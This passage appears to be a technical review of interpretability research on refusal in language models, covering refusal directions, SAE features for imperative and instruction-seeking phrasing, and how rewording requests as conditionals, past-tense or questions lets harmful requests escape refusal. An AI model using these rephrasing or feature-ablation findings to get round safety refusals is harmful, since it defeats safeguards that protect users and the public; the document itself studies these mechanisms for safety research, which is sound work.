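If a difference in means is a sum of several properties, it should be possible to separate them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each activation from one set of replies with the most similar activation from the other, subtracted the two, and trained an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 16 features and its decoder has no constant term, so it rebuilds each difference as a sum of features with positive weights. The pairing works somewhat like matching prompts by hand, because subtraction cancels the properties that two similar activations share.

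One vector came from contrasting answers to medical research questions with answers to general instructions. Its parts included cell-signalling terms, medical treatment, a tendency to present topics through research studies, and frequent use of the word "patients". This "medical" vector therefore combined subject matter with register and word choice.

To test whether each part had a consistent effect, the researchers steered the models on 128 instructions, had a language model name the concept that each reply had gained, and measured how similar the names were. The parts were more consistent on average than the whole vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In Llama's middle layer, for example, the average similarity for the medical contrast was 0.455 for the parts and 0.176 for the whole. The exception was a whole vector that already represented one narrow topic.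 The comparison somewhat favours the parts, because language-model judges had already discarded unclear ones. Applying the same selection to randomly chosen differences accounted for some of the improvement but not all.

The other contrast, between unsafe and safe replies, produced an "unsafe response" vector, which is not the refusal direction. Some of its parts represented rejecting a request or calling it illegal, the opposite of what the vector's name suggests. Removing such a part measurably changed the vector's effect in three of four settings. Hiramatsu and colleagues used activations from replies and did not look for grammatical mood. Applying their method to activations from prompts labelled by mood would directly test whether b is part of the standard refusal direction.

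### How many directions refusal needs

A single vector can control refusal even if other vectors can too. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, investigated how many directions are enough by testing sets of one, two, three and five in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They count a behaviour as one-dimensional if adding one direction reliably produces it, removing that direction reliably stops it, and further directions improve control very little.

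Removing one direction was nearly enough to stop refusals that come from safety training in both models. When the models refused because they were instructed to decline every request, removing even five directions was not enough. It had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. The researchers derived these five directions from harmless questions, each followed once by a refusal and once by an answer. Since the question was identical both times, its grammar cancelled out exactly and only the reply differed.

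The safety directions also did little to stop refusals that followed an instruction. If the safety direction contained only g, the preparation for a refusal, removing it should have stopped these refusals too. It must therefore include something specific to safety, which could be harm, suspicious vocabulary or form. Joad and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma-2 9B. Removing a safety direction left 34% to 45% of refusals in place for incomplete, impossible and similar requests, compared with at most 15% in the other categories.

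This result is compatible with the multiple refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, including multidimensional "cones" of directions, because several directions may each be enough to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also obtained similar control from vectors computed in different ways. However, two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, since later layers may combine them, so changing one can alter the effect of the other.

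The number of directions that researchers find also depends on their prompts. To find more than one, they usually pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtract the harmless prompt's activations from the harmful prompt's, and look at how the differences vary across pairs. In the simple model above, each difference is a + k b, where k is 1 if only the harmful prompt is a command, −1 if only the harmless one is, and 0 if their forms match. If the pairing is random and half the prompts in each set are commands, k averages 0 but has a variance of 0.5. The form vector b therefore disappears from the average difference but still appears as a major direction of variation. Pairing prompts of the same form makes k = 0 every time, which removes b from both.

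This matters most for principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average difference before finding directions. In the simple model, that step removes a and leaves only b. This step may help explain why PCA controlled safety refusals less well in Llama than two methods that keep the average, although topic and vocabulary also vary between prompts.

### The circuits a refusal vector acts through

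Properties that enter a refusal vector by accident may have no effect when researchers add the vector to a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effects of refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared steered and unsteered runs and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the reply. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect.

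Two other vectors were trained in Gemma and Llama, one to predict the words of suitable replies and one to favour one kind of reply over another. Their cosine similarities with the difference-in-means vector were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the three vectors' circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each vector worked almost as well through a circuit found for another. Some overlap is to be expected because all three vectors lead to similar replies. But the pathway is specific, since random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

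The vectors mainly change the information that attention moves, and have much less effect on which positions it comes from. When Cheng and colleagues froze the attention scores, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, steering lost an average of 8.83% of its effect. It lost 64% when they froze the values, which carry the information. They also translated the vector's contribution to individual attention heads into the nearest vocabulary words. For one head in Gemma, all three vectors produced words close to "forbidden". This technique can identify a concept that has its own word, but it would probably miss a grammatical property such as the imperative.

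Two vectors with a cosine of 0.42 share only about 18% of their squared length (0.42² ≈ 0.18), so much of each vector can differ without much change in the pathway it uses. Removing 85% to 96% of a vector's entries also left most of its steering effect intact. A component that encodes grammatical form could be among the parts that have little effect on later layers. It would still contribute to the refusal signal, because the projection uses the whole vector. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that a direction is free enough of grammatical form to compare the refusal signals of commands and questions.

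## How grammatical features raise and lower the refusal signal

A refusal direction can accidentally reflect the grammar of the prompts used to compute it, so a higher refusal signal for commands does not prove that grammar affects the model's decision. A more direct test is to change a grammatical feature in an early layer, before the refusal signal has formed, and check whether the model then refuses. Klerings and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-2 2B and concluded that the model's refusals depend partly on an internal signal for the imperative, the mood of commands.

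### Following the refusal signal back to earlier layers

Their method comes from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, who wanted to know what makes the refusal signal rise in the first place. They took the refusal direction r from layer 15 of Gemma-2 2B, at the last token of the chat template, and looked for changes at layer 5 that would raise the signal R. For each token of the prompt, they computed the gradient

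g = ∂R / ∂h₅,

where h₅ is the token's activation at layer 5. Each entry of g is the rate at which R rises when the matching entry of h₅ increases. An SAE feature with direction d then gets the score

RG = d · g,

because adding a small amount ε of the feature changes R by about ε × RG. As in attribution patching, one backward pass through the network is enough to score every feature.

Suppose activations have two entries and g = (2, −1). A feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) scores 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, so adding 0.1 of it raises R by about 0.22. A feature with direction (−0.6, 0.8) scores −1.2 − 0.8 = −2, so adding it lowers R.

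Lee, Breck and Arditi tried the method on three innocent requests they had written to be close to the border of refusal, including one that asked for a strategy for hugging a person. Gemma answered all three. For the hugging request, the highest-scoring features had labels such as sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the lowest-scoring ones concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures. When the researchers added one of the top features to the prompt's tokens, at about its strongest recorded activation, the model refused and gave a reason that matched the feature. Randomly chosen features moved R less. Three hand-written prompts are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked layer 5 arbitrarily.

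Almost all the labels they list for the top features concern content, and none concerns grammatical mood. Klerings and colleagues worked with the same model and refusal direction but looked specifically for grammatical features. Their experiment can therefore show that such features affect refusal, but not that they matter as much as features for harm.

### Borderline prompts and a filter for grammar

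A gradient is a slope at one point, so the scores depend on the prompts. If a prompt has already pushed the refusal signal as high as it will go, adding more of any feature changes little and every score is close to zero. The logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, has a slope of y(1 − y) at height y, so its slope is 0.25 halfway up and about 0.01 at a height of 0.99. Lee, Breck and Arditi suggested that the refusal signal levels off in a similar way but did not test this.

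Klerings and colleagues therefore computed the gradients on harmful conditionals that Gemma-2 2B answered. The model answered more harmful prompts phrased as conditionals than in any other form, so conditionals supplied the most prompts near the boundary. The researchers averaged each feature's score over these prompts and repeated the procedure at each of the first five layers, where models tend to represent syntax.

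They then filtered the features by grammar, keeping those whose average activation was higher on commands than on conditionals in ordinary text from outside the refusal benchmark. From the 50 highest-scoring features remaining in each layer, they chose by hand those whose labels referred to syntactic form, mood or phrasing.

Using outside text prevents the filter from selecting features tied to the benchmark's topics, but the commands and conditionals then differ in more than grammar. The commands came from the dialogue of a television comedy and from Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, while the conditionals came from another collection, so a feature for casual speech might also be more active on the commands. The filter also accepted any positive difference, however small. Finding grammatical features therefore depended mostly on the labels and the people reading them.

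The procedure also ignores how much a feature normally changes between the two forms. Its contribution to the difference in refusal between a command and a conditional is roughly

RG × (activation in the command − activation in the conditional),

the same product that attribution patching uses. Suppose feature A has a score of 2 and its activation differs by 0.1 between the forms, while feature B has a score of 0.5 and differs by 4. A contributes 0.2 to the difference in R and B contributes 2, yet a ranking by RG puts A first. The researchers used steering to confirm that the features they picked could affect refusal, but they did not report how much of the natural difference between commands and conditionals passes through them.

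### Turning the imperative feature up and down

For their main result, Klerings and colleagues added a layer-5 feature labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands" at every token of the non-imperative prompts. With greedy decoding, Gemma-2 2B had answered 97 of the 700 harmful prompts in the seven non-imperative forms. With the feature added, it refused all 97. It also refused 49% to 66% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding JBB-Behaviors prompts it had previously answered, depending on the form.

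As a control, the researchers steered with three randomly chosen SAE features, using the same multipliers. The model refused an average of 18.21% of the 97 harmful prompts (53 refusals in 291 trials). The imperative feature was more than five times as effective.

Turning the feature down had a weaker effect. Gemma had refused all 100 harmful commands, and it stopped refusing 23 of them. Only 8 of those 23 replies were harmful. In the other 15, the model went along with the request but provided nothing harmful. For example, when a prompt asked it to argue in favour of something terrible, it wrote about what the world would lose. The model also answered 9 of the 25 harmless commands it had refused.

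The researchers repeated the search in two larger models. In Qwen-2.5 7B, they had SAEs for only four layers and found a feature labelled "instructions" in layer 11. In Llama-3.1 8B, they found a feature in layer 5 for phrases about getting guidance or instructions.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused after turning the feature up (%) | Harmless prompts refused after turning it up (%) | Harmful commands complied with after turning it down (%) |
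|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 100.0 | 55.4 | 23.0 (8.0 with a harmful answer) |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 97.2 | 57.5 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 | 43.6 | 3.1 |

The first two columns cover only prompts the model answered before steering. Turning the feature up had a similar effect in all three models, so the effect is probably not specific to one small model or one set of SAEs. Turning it down barely affected Llama. For Qwen and Llama, the study gives a single compliance figure that doesn't separate harmful from harmless replies, and it reports no trials with random features.

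### A gate or a sum

Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a "soft AND-gate", in which refusal depends on a harm signal and an imperative signal together. As evidence, they report that the feature caused models to refuse every harmful prompt but only about half of the harmless ones, and that models almost never refused everyday commands in a control experiment.

A strict AND-gate is on only when both inputs are on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that removing either input should turn the output off, and that restoring one input should do nothing while the other is missing. Gemma-2 2B does not behave this way, since it refuses 76 of 100 harmful conditionals and still refuses 77 of 100 harmful commands when the imperative feature is turned down. A soft gate therefore has to mean something weaker, such as an imperative signal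 that amplifies the effect of harmful content.

The same results could come from a simpler mechanism. To use invented numbers, suppose the model adds a harm score H and a form score F and refuses whenever the total reaches 10. A command has F = 2 and a conditional has F = 0. Turning the imperative feature up adds 5 to the total, and turning it down subtracts 3.

| Request | H | Conditional | Command | Conditional, feature up | Command, feature down |
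|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1 | 1: answers | 3: answers | 6: answers | 0: answers |
| Harmless, slightly suspicious | 4 | 4: answers | 6: answers | 9: answers | 3: answers |
| Harmless, very suspicious | 7 | 7: answers | 9: answers | 12: refuses | 6: answers |
| Harmful, borderline | 9 | 9: answers | 11: refuses | 14: refuses | 8: answers |
| Harmful, blatant | 14 | 14: refuses | 16: refuses | 19: refuses | 13: refuses |

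The sum reproduces all the main findings. The model answers everyday commands and refuses some harmful requests only when they are phrased as commands. Turning the feature up makes the model refuse every harmful request and some harmless ones, while turning it down stops refusals only in borderline cases. The command form adds the same 2 points however harmful the request is, but the feature pushes more harmful prompts than harmless ones over the refusal threshold because the harmful ones start closer to it.

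The sum model can also match Gemma's unsteered refusal counts. Changing conditionals into commands raises refusals from 76 to 100 for harmful requests and from 8 to 25 for harmless ones. For the sum model to produce these increases, 24 of the harmful requests and 17 of the harmless ones must have a harm score between 8 and 10. In samples of 100, the difference between 24 and 17 could be due to chance.

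A soft gate can be written as a product, with F = 1 for conditionals and 1.25 for commands, and refusal whenever H × F reaches 10. This gives the same unsteered decisions as the sum for all five requests in the table. The borderline harmful request, for instance, scores 9 as a conditional and 11.25 as a command. The resemblance is not a coincidence, since

H × F ≥ 10 exactly when log₁₀ H + log₁₀ F ≥ 1.

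The product is a sum on a logarithmic scale, and a record of refusals cannot show which scale the model uses. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos et al., 2011) describes this as a general problem in psychology and illustrates it with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. An interaction that disappears when the scale changes is called removable. Only crossover interactions, where a factor raises the outcome in one condition and lowers it in another, survive every change of scale. The imperative feature raised refusal for both harmful and harmless prompts, so these results contain no crossover.

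Evidence for an interaction between features comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They trained a factorization machine, a classifier that scores a prompt by

ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢ xᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢ xⱼ,

where xᵢ is the activation of feature i. The last sum runs over pairs of features and allows two features to count for more together than separately, as in a soft gate. In Llama-3.1 8B, switching off features found with this classifier ended refusal far more often than switching off those with the largest weights in a linear probe, which worked for only 101 of 861 prompts. But the researchers picked the first group for its similarity to features that they already knew to affect refusal. That head start may explain the advantage as well as the pair terms do.

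One experiment that would help distinguish a gate from a sum is to turn up the imperative feature on everyday requests, such as how to prune a rose bush. If the signals add, a strong enough push should make the model refuse even these requests, whereas if a gate requires some harm, the model should not refuse them however strong the push. The control by Klerings and colleagues did not use steering or test Gemma-2 2B. Prakash and colleagues made Gemma refuse a question about the benefits of meditation by increasing a group of features, but some of those features concerned harm.

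The other experiment needs only refusal signals from unsteered prompts:

I = [R(harmful command) − R(harmful conditional)] − [R(harmless command) − R(harmless conditional)].

If the effects of harm and form on R are additive, I is zero on average. A positive value would mean that the command form raises the signal more when the content is harmful. Any grammatical signal included in the refusal direction by accident adds the same amount to both brackets, so it cancels. The warning about scales still applies because R could be a nonlinear function of some earlier score, but R is closer to the decision than a count of refusals.

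### How much the flipped prompts prove

Chance is very unlikely to explain 97 refusals out of 97. If the prompts were independent, the true refusal rate would be at least 97% with 95% confidence. They are not, because several can be versions of one request. However, the 24 conditionals among them all come from different requests, and 24 refusals out of 24 would still put the rate at 88% or more with the same confidence.

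A greater concern is how the researchers chose the steering strengths. For each feature, they tried 21 multipliers of its maximum activation, from −5 to 5, and measured the effect on R. To cause refusal, they used the multiplier that raised R furthest above the average for refused prompts. They discarded features that could not move R to the boundaries they had set. Earlier work had established that R largely controls refusal, so any feature that passed this selection was likely to have a near-perfect flip rate. The experiment's new finding is that features labeled as relating to commands and instructions can move R that far from an early layer.

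The random features did not go through the same selection. They received the multipliers that suited the imperative feature, and since each multiplier applies to a feature's own maximum, the pushes may have differed in size. The 18% rate might rise if each random feature had its own multiplier search. A fairer comparison would use features with equally high gradient scores but no connection to grammar, tune each one separately, and test whether the imperative feature still stands out.

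The best multiplier for the imperative feature was 1.5, so steering added one and a half times the feature's strongest recorded activation at every token. No ordinary command activates the feature that strongly throughout. Such strong steering risks corrupting the activations, which is probably why R rose with the multiplier but fell again at very high strengths. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in values from a real, closely matched prompt, which disturbs the model less. Here, that would mean giving a conditional the feature's activations from the matching command. The resulting change in R would measure the feature's effect in normal use.

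The choice of steering strengths also explains part of the gap between 100% when turning the feature up and 23% when turning it down. The researchers used the most effective strength to cause refusal. Because strong negative steering can change the topic, they suppressed refusal with the weakest strength that brought the average R for commands below the average for answered prompts. Roughly half the commands should then have had a signal typical of an answered prompt, yet the model stopped refusing only 23 of the 100. Either R varies a great deal between prompts, or something besides R at that layer and position keeps the model refusing.

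The researchers did not test random features on the harmless prompts or when turning the feature down. This makes the 23% hard to interpret, because random features caused refusal in 18% of the cases where the researchers did test them. WildGuard is also known to be biased towards labelling replies as refusals, which would make steering look somewhat better at causing refusal and worse at ending it. But the researchers spot-checked outputs by hand, and a judging error of a few per cent could not produce the gap between 18% and 100%.

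### Imperative mood or a request for instructions

The label "imperative forms of verbs" may not describe what the feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that labels based only on the text that activates a feature often miss its effect on a model's output. Descriptions based on both the input and the output worked best. Klerings and colleagues say they interpret features mainly by their effects, but those effects are more or fewer refusals, which any feature upstream of refusal would produce, whatever it represents.

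The study's other steering results give a better idea of what the features have in common. The table lists the nine features in Gemma-2 2B that passed the selection, with the percentage of previously answered prompts that the model refused after steering.

| Layer | Label, shortened | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinitives for actions or instructions | 97.9 | 38.3 |
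| 3 | Phrases beginning with "how to" | 95.9 | 31.3 |
| 4 | Modal verbs, obligation or necessity | 82.5 | 19.8 |
| 4 | Actions or instructions for what to do | 93.8 | 35.1 |
| 4 | Requests for information and suggestions | 78.4 | 18.1 |
| 4 | Phrases or questions beginning with "how to" | 90.7 | 26.2 |
| 5 | Imperative verbs, actions or commands | 100.0 | 55.4 |
| 5 | Phrases suggesting actions or instructions | 96.9 | 38.9 |
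| 5 | Directive phrases for showing something | 97.9 | 48.0 |

Only one label mentions the imperative. "How to prune a rose bush" contains no imperative verb, and a request for suggestions is often a question, but features for both caused refusal in most cases. All nine involve someone wanting to be told what to do or how to do it. The labels in Qwen and Llama, "instructions" and "getting guidance or instructions", fit this description better than they fit a grammatical mood. In the appendix on those two models, the researchers describe a sensitivity to "the directive form in which instructions are expressed", which is a broader claim than one about syntax.

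A feature that distinguishes requests for usable instructions from requests for a general account would reflect both register and content, because the two kinds of request differ in more than grammar. A model that refuses instructions more readily than discussion may be following a sensible policy, but that would not excuse harmful answers when a user asks for the same instructions in a conditional sentence.

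The researchers could use harmless sentences to test whether the feature represents grammatical mood or a request for instructions. "Have a lovely weekend" and "Imagine a garden in June" are imperatives that request no instructions, while "I need to know how to prune a rose bush" requests instructions without an imperative. A feature for grammatical mood should be active only on the first two sentences, and a feature for instructions only on the third. The researchers could also ask the steered model to restate the request in its own words. If the model restates a conditional as a demand for step-by-step directions, steering has changed the apparent request as well as its grammar. Lee, Breck and Arditi saw changes of this kind with content features. After they added the "infectious disease" feature to an ordinary question about a laboratory experiment, the model's refusal referred to a potentially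 dangerous pathogen.

### Whether refusal needs the imperative

Klerings and colleagues conclude that their results suggest syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". That it is not sufficient is well supported, since models answer everyday commands, but the claim that it is necessary conflicts with the paper's own counts. If refusal required the imperative form, Gemma-2 2B would refuse no harmful request in any other form. It refused 603 of the 700 such requests (86%), including 98 of the 100 phrased as statements.

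The claim might still hold for the internal feature, which could be active to some degree in all eight forms. But when the researchers turned the feature down, the model still refused 77 of the 100 harmful commands. The claim could still be true if other features took over. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little until something disrupts the main component and then take over part of its function. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. In such cases, removing a component has a small effect even if it normally matters a great deal.

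Prakash and colleagues found backups of this kind in the refusal mechanism of the same Gemma model and of Llama-3.1 8B. They searched for sets of features whose joint removal ended refusal. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features they found were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Yet leaving these inactive features out of the removal reduced the number of prompts on which it worked from about 600 to 372, out of 861, probably because they become active when the other features are removed. In both models, most of the features had labels about punctuation or programming, and only some had labels related to harm. The researchers suggest that the punctuation and programming features may encode general grammatical structure, or that the text used for labelling was unsuitable.

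Backups could therefore explain why turning down one imperative feature so seldom ends refusal. Turning down all nine features together would be a stronger test, but Klerings and colleagues report results only for single features. However, the nine features could be jointly necessary only if they were active in the 603 non-imperative prompts that the model refused. A signal present in commands, statements, questions and noun phrases would represent a request for something, not the imperative mood. The data support the weaker claim that features related to commands and instructions make refusal more likely.

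### Harm features upstream of refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the influence of content in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the ten SAE features closest to the refusal direction at each layer, then used attribution patching to keep the 20 with the most influence overall. They called the features that appeared in all seven categories refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama), and the remaining features in each category harm features.

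They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and recorded what happened to the refusal features at the closing markers of the chat template. The suppression rate is the share of the refusal features' activation that disappears:

ΔA = (A_before − A_after) / A_before.

| Model | Suppression by harm features | Suppression by random features | Fall in the probability of "I", harm features | Fall in the probability of "I", random features |
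|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The word "I" matters because these models usually begin a refusal with it. Each random set contained 100 times as many features as the harm set, which makes it a more demanding control than three single features. The result is evidence for a path from harm features to refusal features, like the one in the hugging example, but across many more prompts.

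The division into harm and refusal features is less certain. It depends on how many categories share a feature, because the two groups were almost equally close to the refusal direction, with average cosines of 0.19 and 0.23. If the prompts in all seven categories had the same grammatical form, a feature for that form would appear in every category and count as a refusal feature. The search could also miss grammatical features, because it considered only the ten features in each layer that align best with the refusal direction. A feature can influence refusal through later layers without ranking among those ten, and the gradient method can find such features.

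Yeo and colleagues also measured the harm and refusal features when wording disguised the harm. They took harmful prompts that the models had answered, had GPT-4o restate them plainly, and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain version. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker in the disguised version than in the plain one, but the harm features were only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker. The Llama result agrees with the probe experiments, in which changing the grammar reduced refusal more than it weakened the harm signal. In Gemma the harm signal also weakened considerably, perhaps because the disguises replaced harmful words as well as changing the grammar, and SAE features are sensitive to particular words.

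This study and the imperative experiment both used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma, before it learned to refuse. In the five middle layers that Yeo and colleagues checked, these SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 after further training on chat data. The imperative feature comes from an earlier layer that they did not check.

The refusal features kept about half of their activation in both models even when the harm features were pushed well below zero. The remaining activation could come from harm features outside the 20 that the researchers kept, from backups, or from the form of the request. Researchers could measure how much comes from form by recording the same refusal features while swapping the imperative feature between matched commands and conditionals.

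## When a change of grammar changes the meaning

A model that answers one wording of a request and refuses another has made a mistake only if both wordings mean the same thing. Grammar often changes what a person is requesting or claiming, and a model that ignored it would misunderstand people. Refusals could therefore depend on grammar partly because the model understands these differences in meaning.

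### Rewordings that keep a request and rewordings that alter it

A simple way to compare two wordings is to ask whether one answer would satisfy both. A recipe satisfies the command "Explain how to bake sourdough bread" and also some rewordings of it.

| Rewording | Would a recipe answer it? |
|---|---|
| How do bakers make sourdough bread? | Yes |
| If someone wanted to bake sourdough bread, what would the steps be? | Yes |
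| How did bakers make sourdough bread? | Perhaps, but an account of village ovens would too |
| How will bakers make sourdough bread? | Not if the user wants a forecast |
| If wheat had never existed, how would people have baked bread? | No |
| The baking of sourdough bread | Unclear, since the phrase names a topic and asks for nothing |

Someone can use a conditional to ask for a recipe or for speculation about a world without wheat, so the grammar alone doesn't show whether the request has changed. Tense doesn't show this either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that future-tense questions got past refusals less often than past-tense ones, and they suggest that models treat questions about history as more benign than hypothetical questions about the future. Treating past-tense questions this way is reasonable when the answer is a historical account, but not when it is a set of usable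 instructions.

Klerings and colleagues used a model to rewrite their requests and told it to keep the meaning the same. They checked grammar and form by hand, but those checks don't show whether a reader would take all eight versions as the same request. The instructions also gave some forms a shade of meaning, requiring the conditional to be hypothetical and the nominalisation to be abstract. The researchers left out the subjunctive because the conditional already covered its hypothetical function. Part of the conditional's effect could therefore come from making requests sound less practical. The replies they counted as failures are still failures, because they counted only harmful replies.

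Checks of meaning sometimes reveal a problem, as they did with some of the indirect questions in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had people check the prompts in *OpenSafeIntent*, a benchmark that varies the intent of a request, which a grammar study tries to keep fixed. Each of its 115 sets contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. Four annotators found that the versions they checked always shared a topic, and that 97.8% of the prompts meant to be ambiguous were. If annotators also judged whether one answer would satisfy all eight grammatical forms of a request, the results would show how much of the measured effect comes from changes in what is being requested.

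### What a question withholds

People also ask models to write slogans, posts and other messages, where the grammar can determine whether the text makes a claim. Farkas and Bruce (2009), in *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions*, explain how an assertion differs from a yes/no question. In their account, each speaker has a list of public commitments, and the propositions that all participants accept form the common ground. An utterance can add to the speaker's commitments, raise an issue and point the conversation towards one or more ways of settling it.

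| Utterance | What the speaker is now committed to | Ways of settling the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is home. | Sam is home | All accept that Sam is home |
| Is Sam home? | Nothing new | All accept that he is, or all accept that he isn't |
| Is Sam home? Yes, he is. | Sam is home | All accept that Sam is home |

The reply "No, he isn't" answers the question but contradicts the assertion. After a contradiction, the conversation can't move on until one speaker backs down or both agree to disagree.

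Anyone who answers "yes" to a question commits to that answer. The person answering is usually not the one who asked, but lecturers often answer their own questions. Farkas and Bruce treat these cases as special only because the same person asks and answers. Under their rules, someone who asks whether Sam is home and then says "Yes, he is" ends up with the same commitment as someone who simply asserts that he is.

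English also has rising declaratives, which combine the word order of a statement with the rising intonation of a question. *A Question of Commitment* (Gunlogson) compares one, "The server's down?", with "Is the server down?" and "The server's down." Farkas and Bruce leave rising declaratives aside, and Farkas and Roelofsen (2016), in *Division of labor in the interpretation of declaratives and interrogatives*, argue that only plain statements and ordinary yes/no questions are unmarked sentence types. *Intonational Commitments* (Rudin 2020) classes rising declaratives as biased questions, which ask for information but also show that the speaker is not neutral about the answer. Changing only a statement's full stop to a question mark may therefore withdraw less of the claim than rewriting it as an ordinary question.

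### A statement, a question and an affirmed question

This theory makes it possible to test whether turning a harmful statement into a question makes refusal less likely because of the question's meaning or because of its form. If meaning is responsible, affirming the question should make refusal as likely as it was for the statement. If form is responsible, affirming the question should have no effect, because the question is still there.

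*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open-weight model, using 108 matched sets. Each set presented one proposition as a statement, as a question and as a question followed by "Yes." The model refused 29.6% of the statements (32 of 108), 8.3% of the questions (9) and 19.4% of the affirmed questions (21). Changing statements to questions therefore reduced refusals by 23, and adding "Yes." reversed about half of that drop (12). Neither explanation predicts this on its own. The model seems to respond both to the commitment that "Yes." restores and to the question form.

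Xu and colleagues then selected the 13 sets in which the model refused the statement but not the plain question or the affirmed question. In these sets, all 13 replies to the affirmed questions endorsed the original proposition, while none of the 12 usable replies to the plain questions did. The model evidently detected how the "Yes" changed the meaning, even though it did not refuse.

The example question that Xu and colleagues print is a rising declarative, a statement punctuated as a question. If most of their questions had this form, the sets differ more in punctuation than in grammatical mood, and the questions were already biased towards the claim. In that case, the fall from 32 refusals to 9 seems larger than the change in meaning justifies.

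### Which part of the difference restores refusal

To find out what kept the model from refusing, the researchers used activation patching. In seven cases from separate development prompts, they first ran the model on a statement that it refused and replaced some of the activations with those from the matching question. Replacing the activation at the punctuation mark alone ended none of the refusals. Replacing only the one at the final position of the prompt ended four of the seven in most of the layers tested, and replacing those at all 22 positions from the punctuation mark to the end ended all seven. In seven further cases, replacing the activation at the punctuation mark alone again ended no refusals, and the full replacement again ended all of them.

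The full replacement's complete success is unsurprising. Information moves only forward through the text, so two prompts that differ only in their last punctuation mark have identical activations before it, and replacing everything from that point on nearly turns one run into the other. The partial replacements are more informative because they show that by layer 52 of 64, the effect of the question has moved away from the punctuation mark and partly reached the end of the prompt.

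For the 13 selected sets, let z(P), z(Q) and z(QA) be the activations at layer 52 for the statement, the question and the affirmed question, taken over the last 21 positions. The difference that remains after affirmation is

m = z(P) − z(QA).

The direction in which questioning moves the activations is

v = (z(Q) − z(P)) / ‖z(Q) − z(P)‖.

The researchers split m into a part along this direction and a remainder:

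m∥ = (m · v) v, m⊥ = m − m∥.

In two dimensions, suppose the statement is at (0, 0), the question at (10, 0) and the affirmed question at (5, 3). Then m = (−5, −3) and v = (1, 0), so m∥ = (−5, 0) and m⊥ = (0, −3). Adding m∥ to the affirmed question moves it to (0, 3), which undoes the rest of the shift caused by questioning and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. In the real model, affirmed questions also lay about halfway between the other two forms.

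| Added to the activations of the affirmed question | Refusals restored (of 13) |
|---|---|
| The whole difference, m | 12 |
| The part along the question shift, m∥ | 11 |
| The remainder, m⊥ | 0 |
| Random directions of matched size | 0 |
| m∥ without its component along the refusal direction | 1 |

Adding m replaces the selected activations with those of the refused statement, so restoring 12 of 13 refusals is close to the expected result. The main finding is that the leftover trace of the question has a measurable effect on refusal in these cases, while the other differences between an affirmed question and a statement, such as the extra word, do not.

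### How the question shift lowers the refusal signal

From layer 46 on, the question shift also pointed away from the refusal direction, with a cosine between −0.58 and −0.62. Turning the statement into a question lowered the refusal signal in 99 of 105 further samples, and affirmation recovered 63% of the drop.

These measurements depend on how the researchers computed the refusal direction. They took 64 scenarios, each written as a statement and as a question, and subtracted the mean activation of the answered prompts from that of the refused ones. The two groups contain different proportions of statements and questions. At the refusal rates of the 108 sets, statements would make up 78% of the refused prompts (32 of 41) and 43% of the answered ones (76 of 175). The refusal direction would then include about a third of the difference in mean activation between statements and questions. This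 could account for some of the negative cosine and some of the measured drop.

The steering results are less vulnerable to the problem because they are counts of actual refusals. m∥ has a cosine of about 0.6 with the refusal direction, so removing its refusal component shortens it by only about a fifth (√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8), yet the number of restored refusals fell from 11 to 1. Adding m∥ to the plain questions, which start with a lower refusal signal, restored none. When the researchers also raised the signal to make up for the lower start, adding m∥ restored 11 refusals, compared with 1 for a random direction of equal size.

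The sample is very small, and the researchers chose its 13 sets, 12% of the 108, because they showed the mismatch. The results therefore explain how affirmed questions escaped refusal in those cases but not how often this happens. Even if the cases were a random sample, 11 out of 13 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to 98%. The rate for the remainder, 0 out of 13, could be as high as 25%. These ranges don't overlap, so the contrast is solid, though neither rate is precise. Xu and colleagues stress these limits. The evidence also comes from a single model, and the researchers built a fixed correction for new prompts from the same 13 cases.

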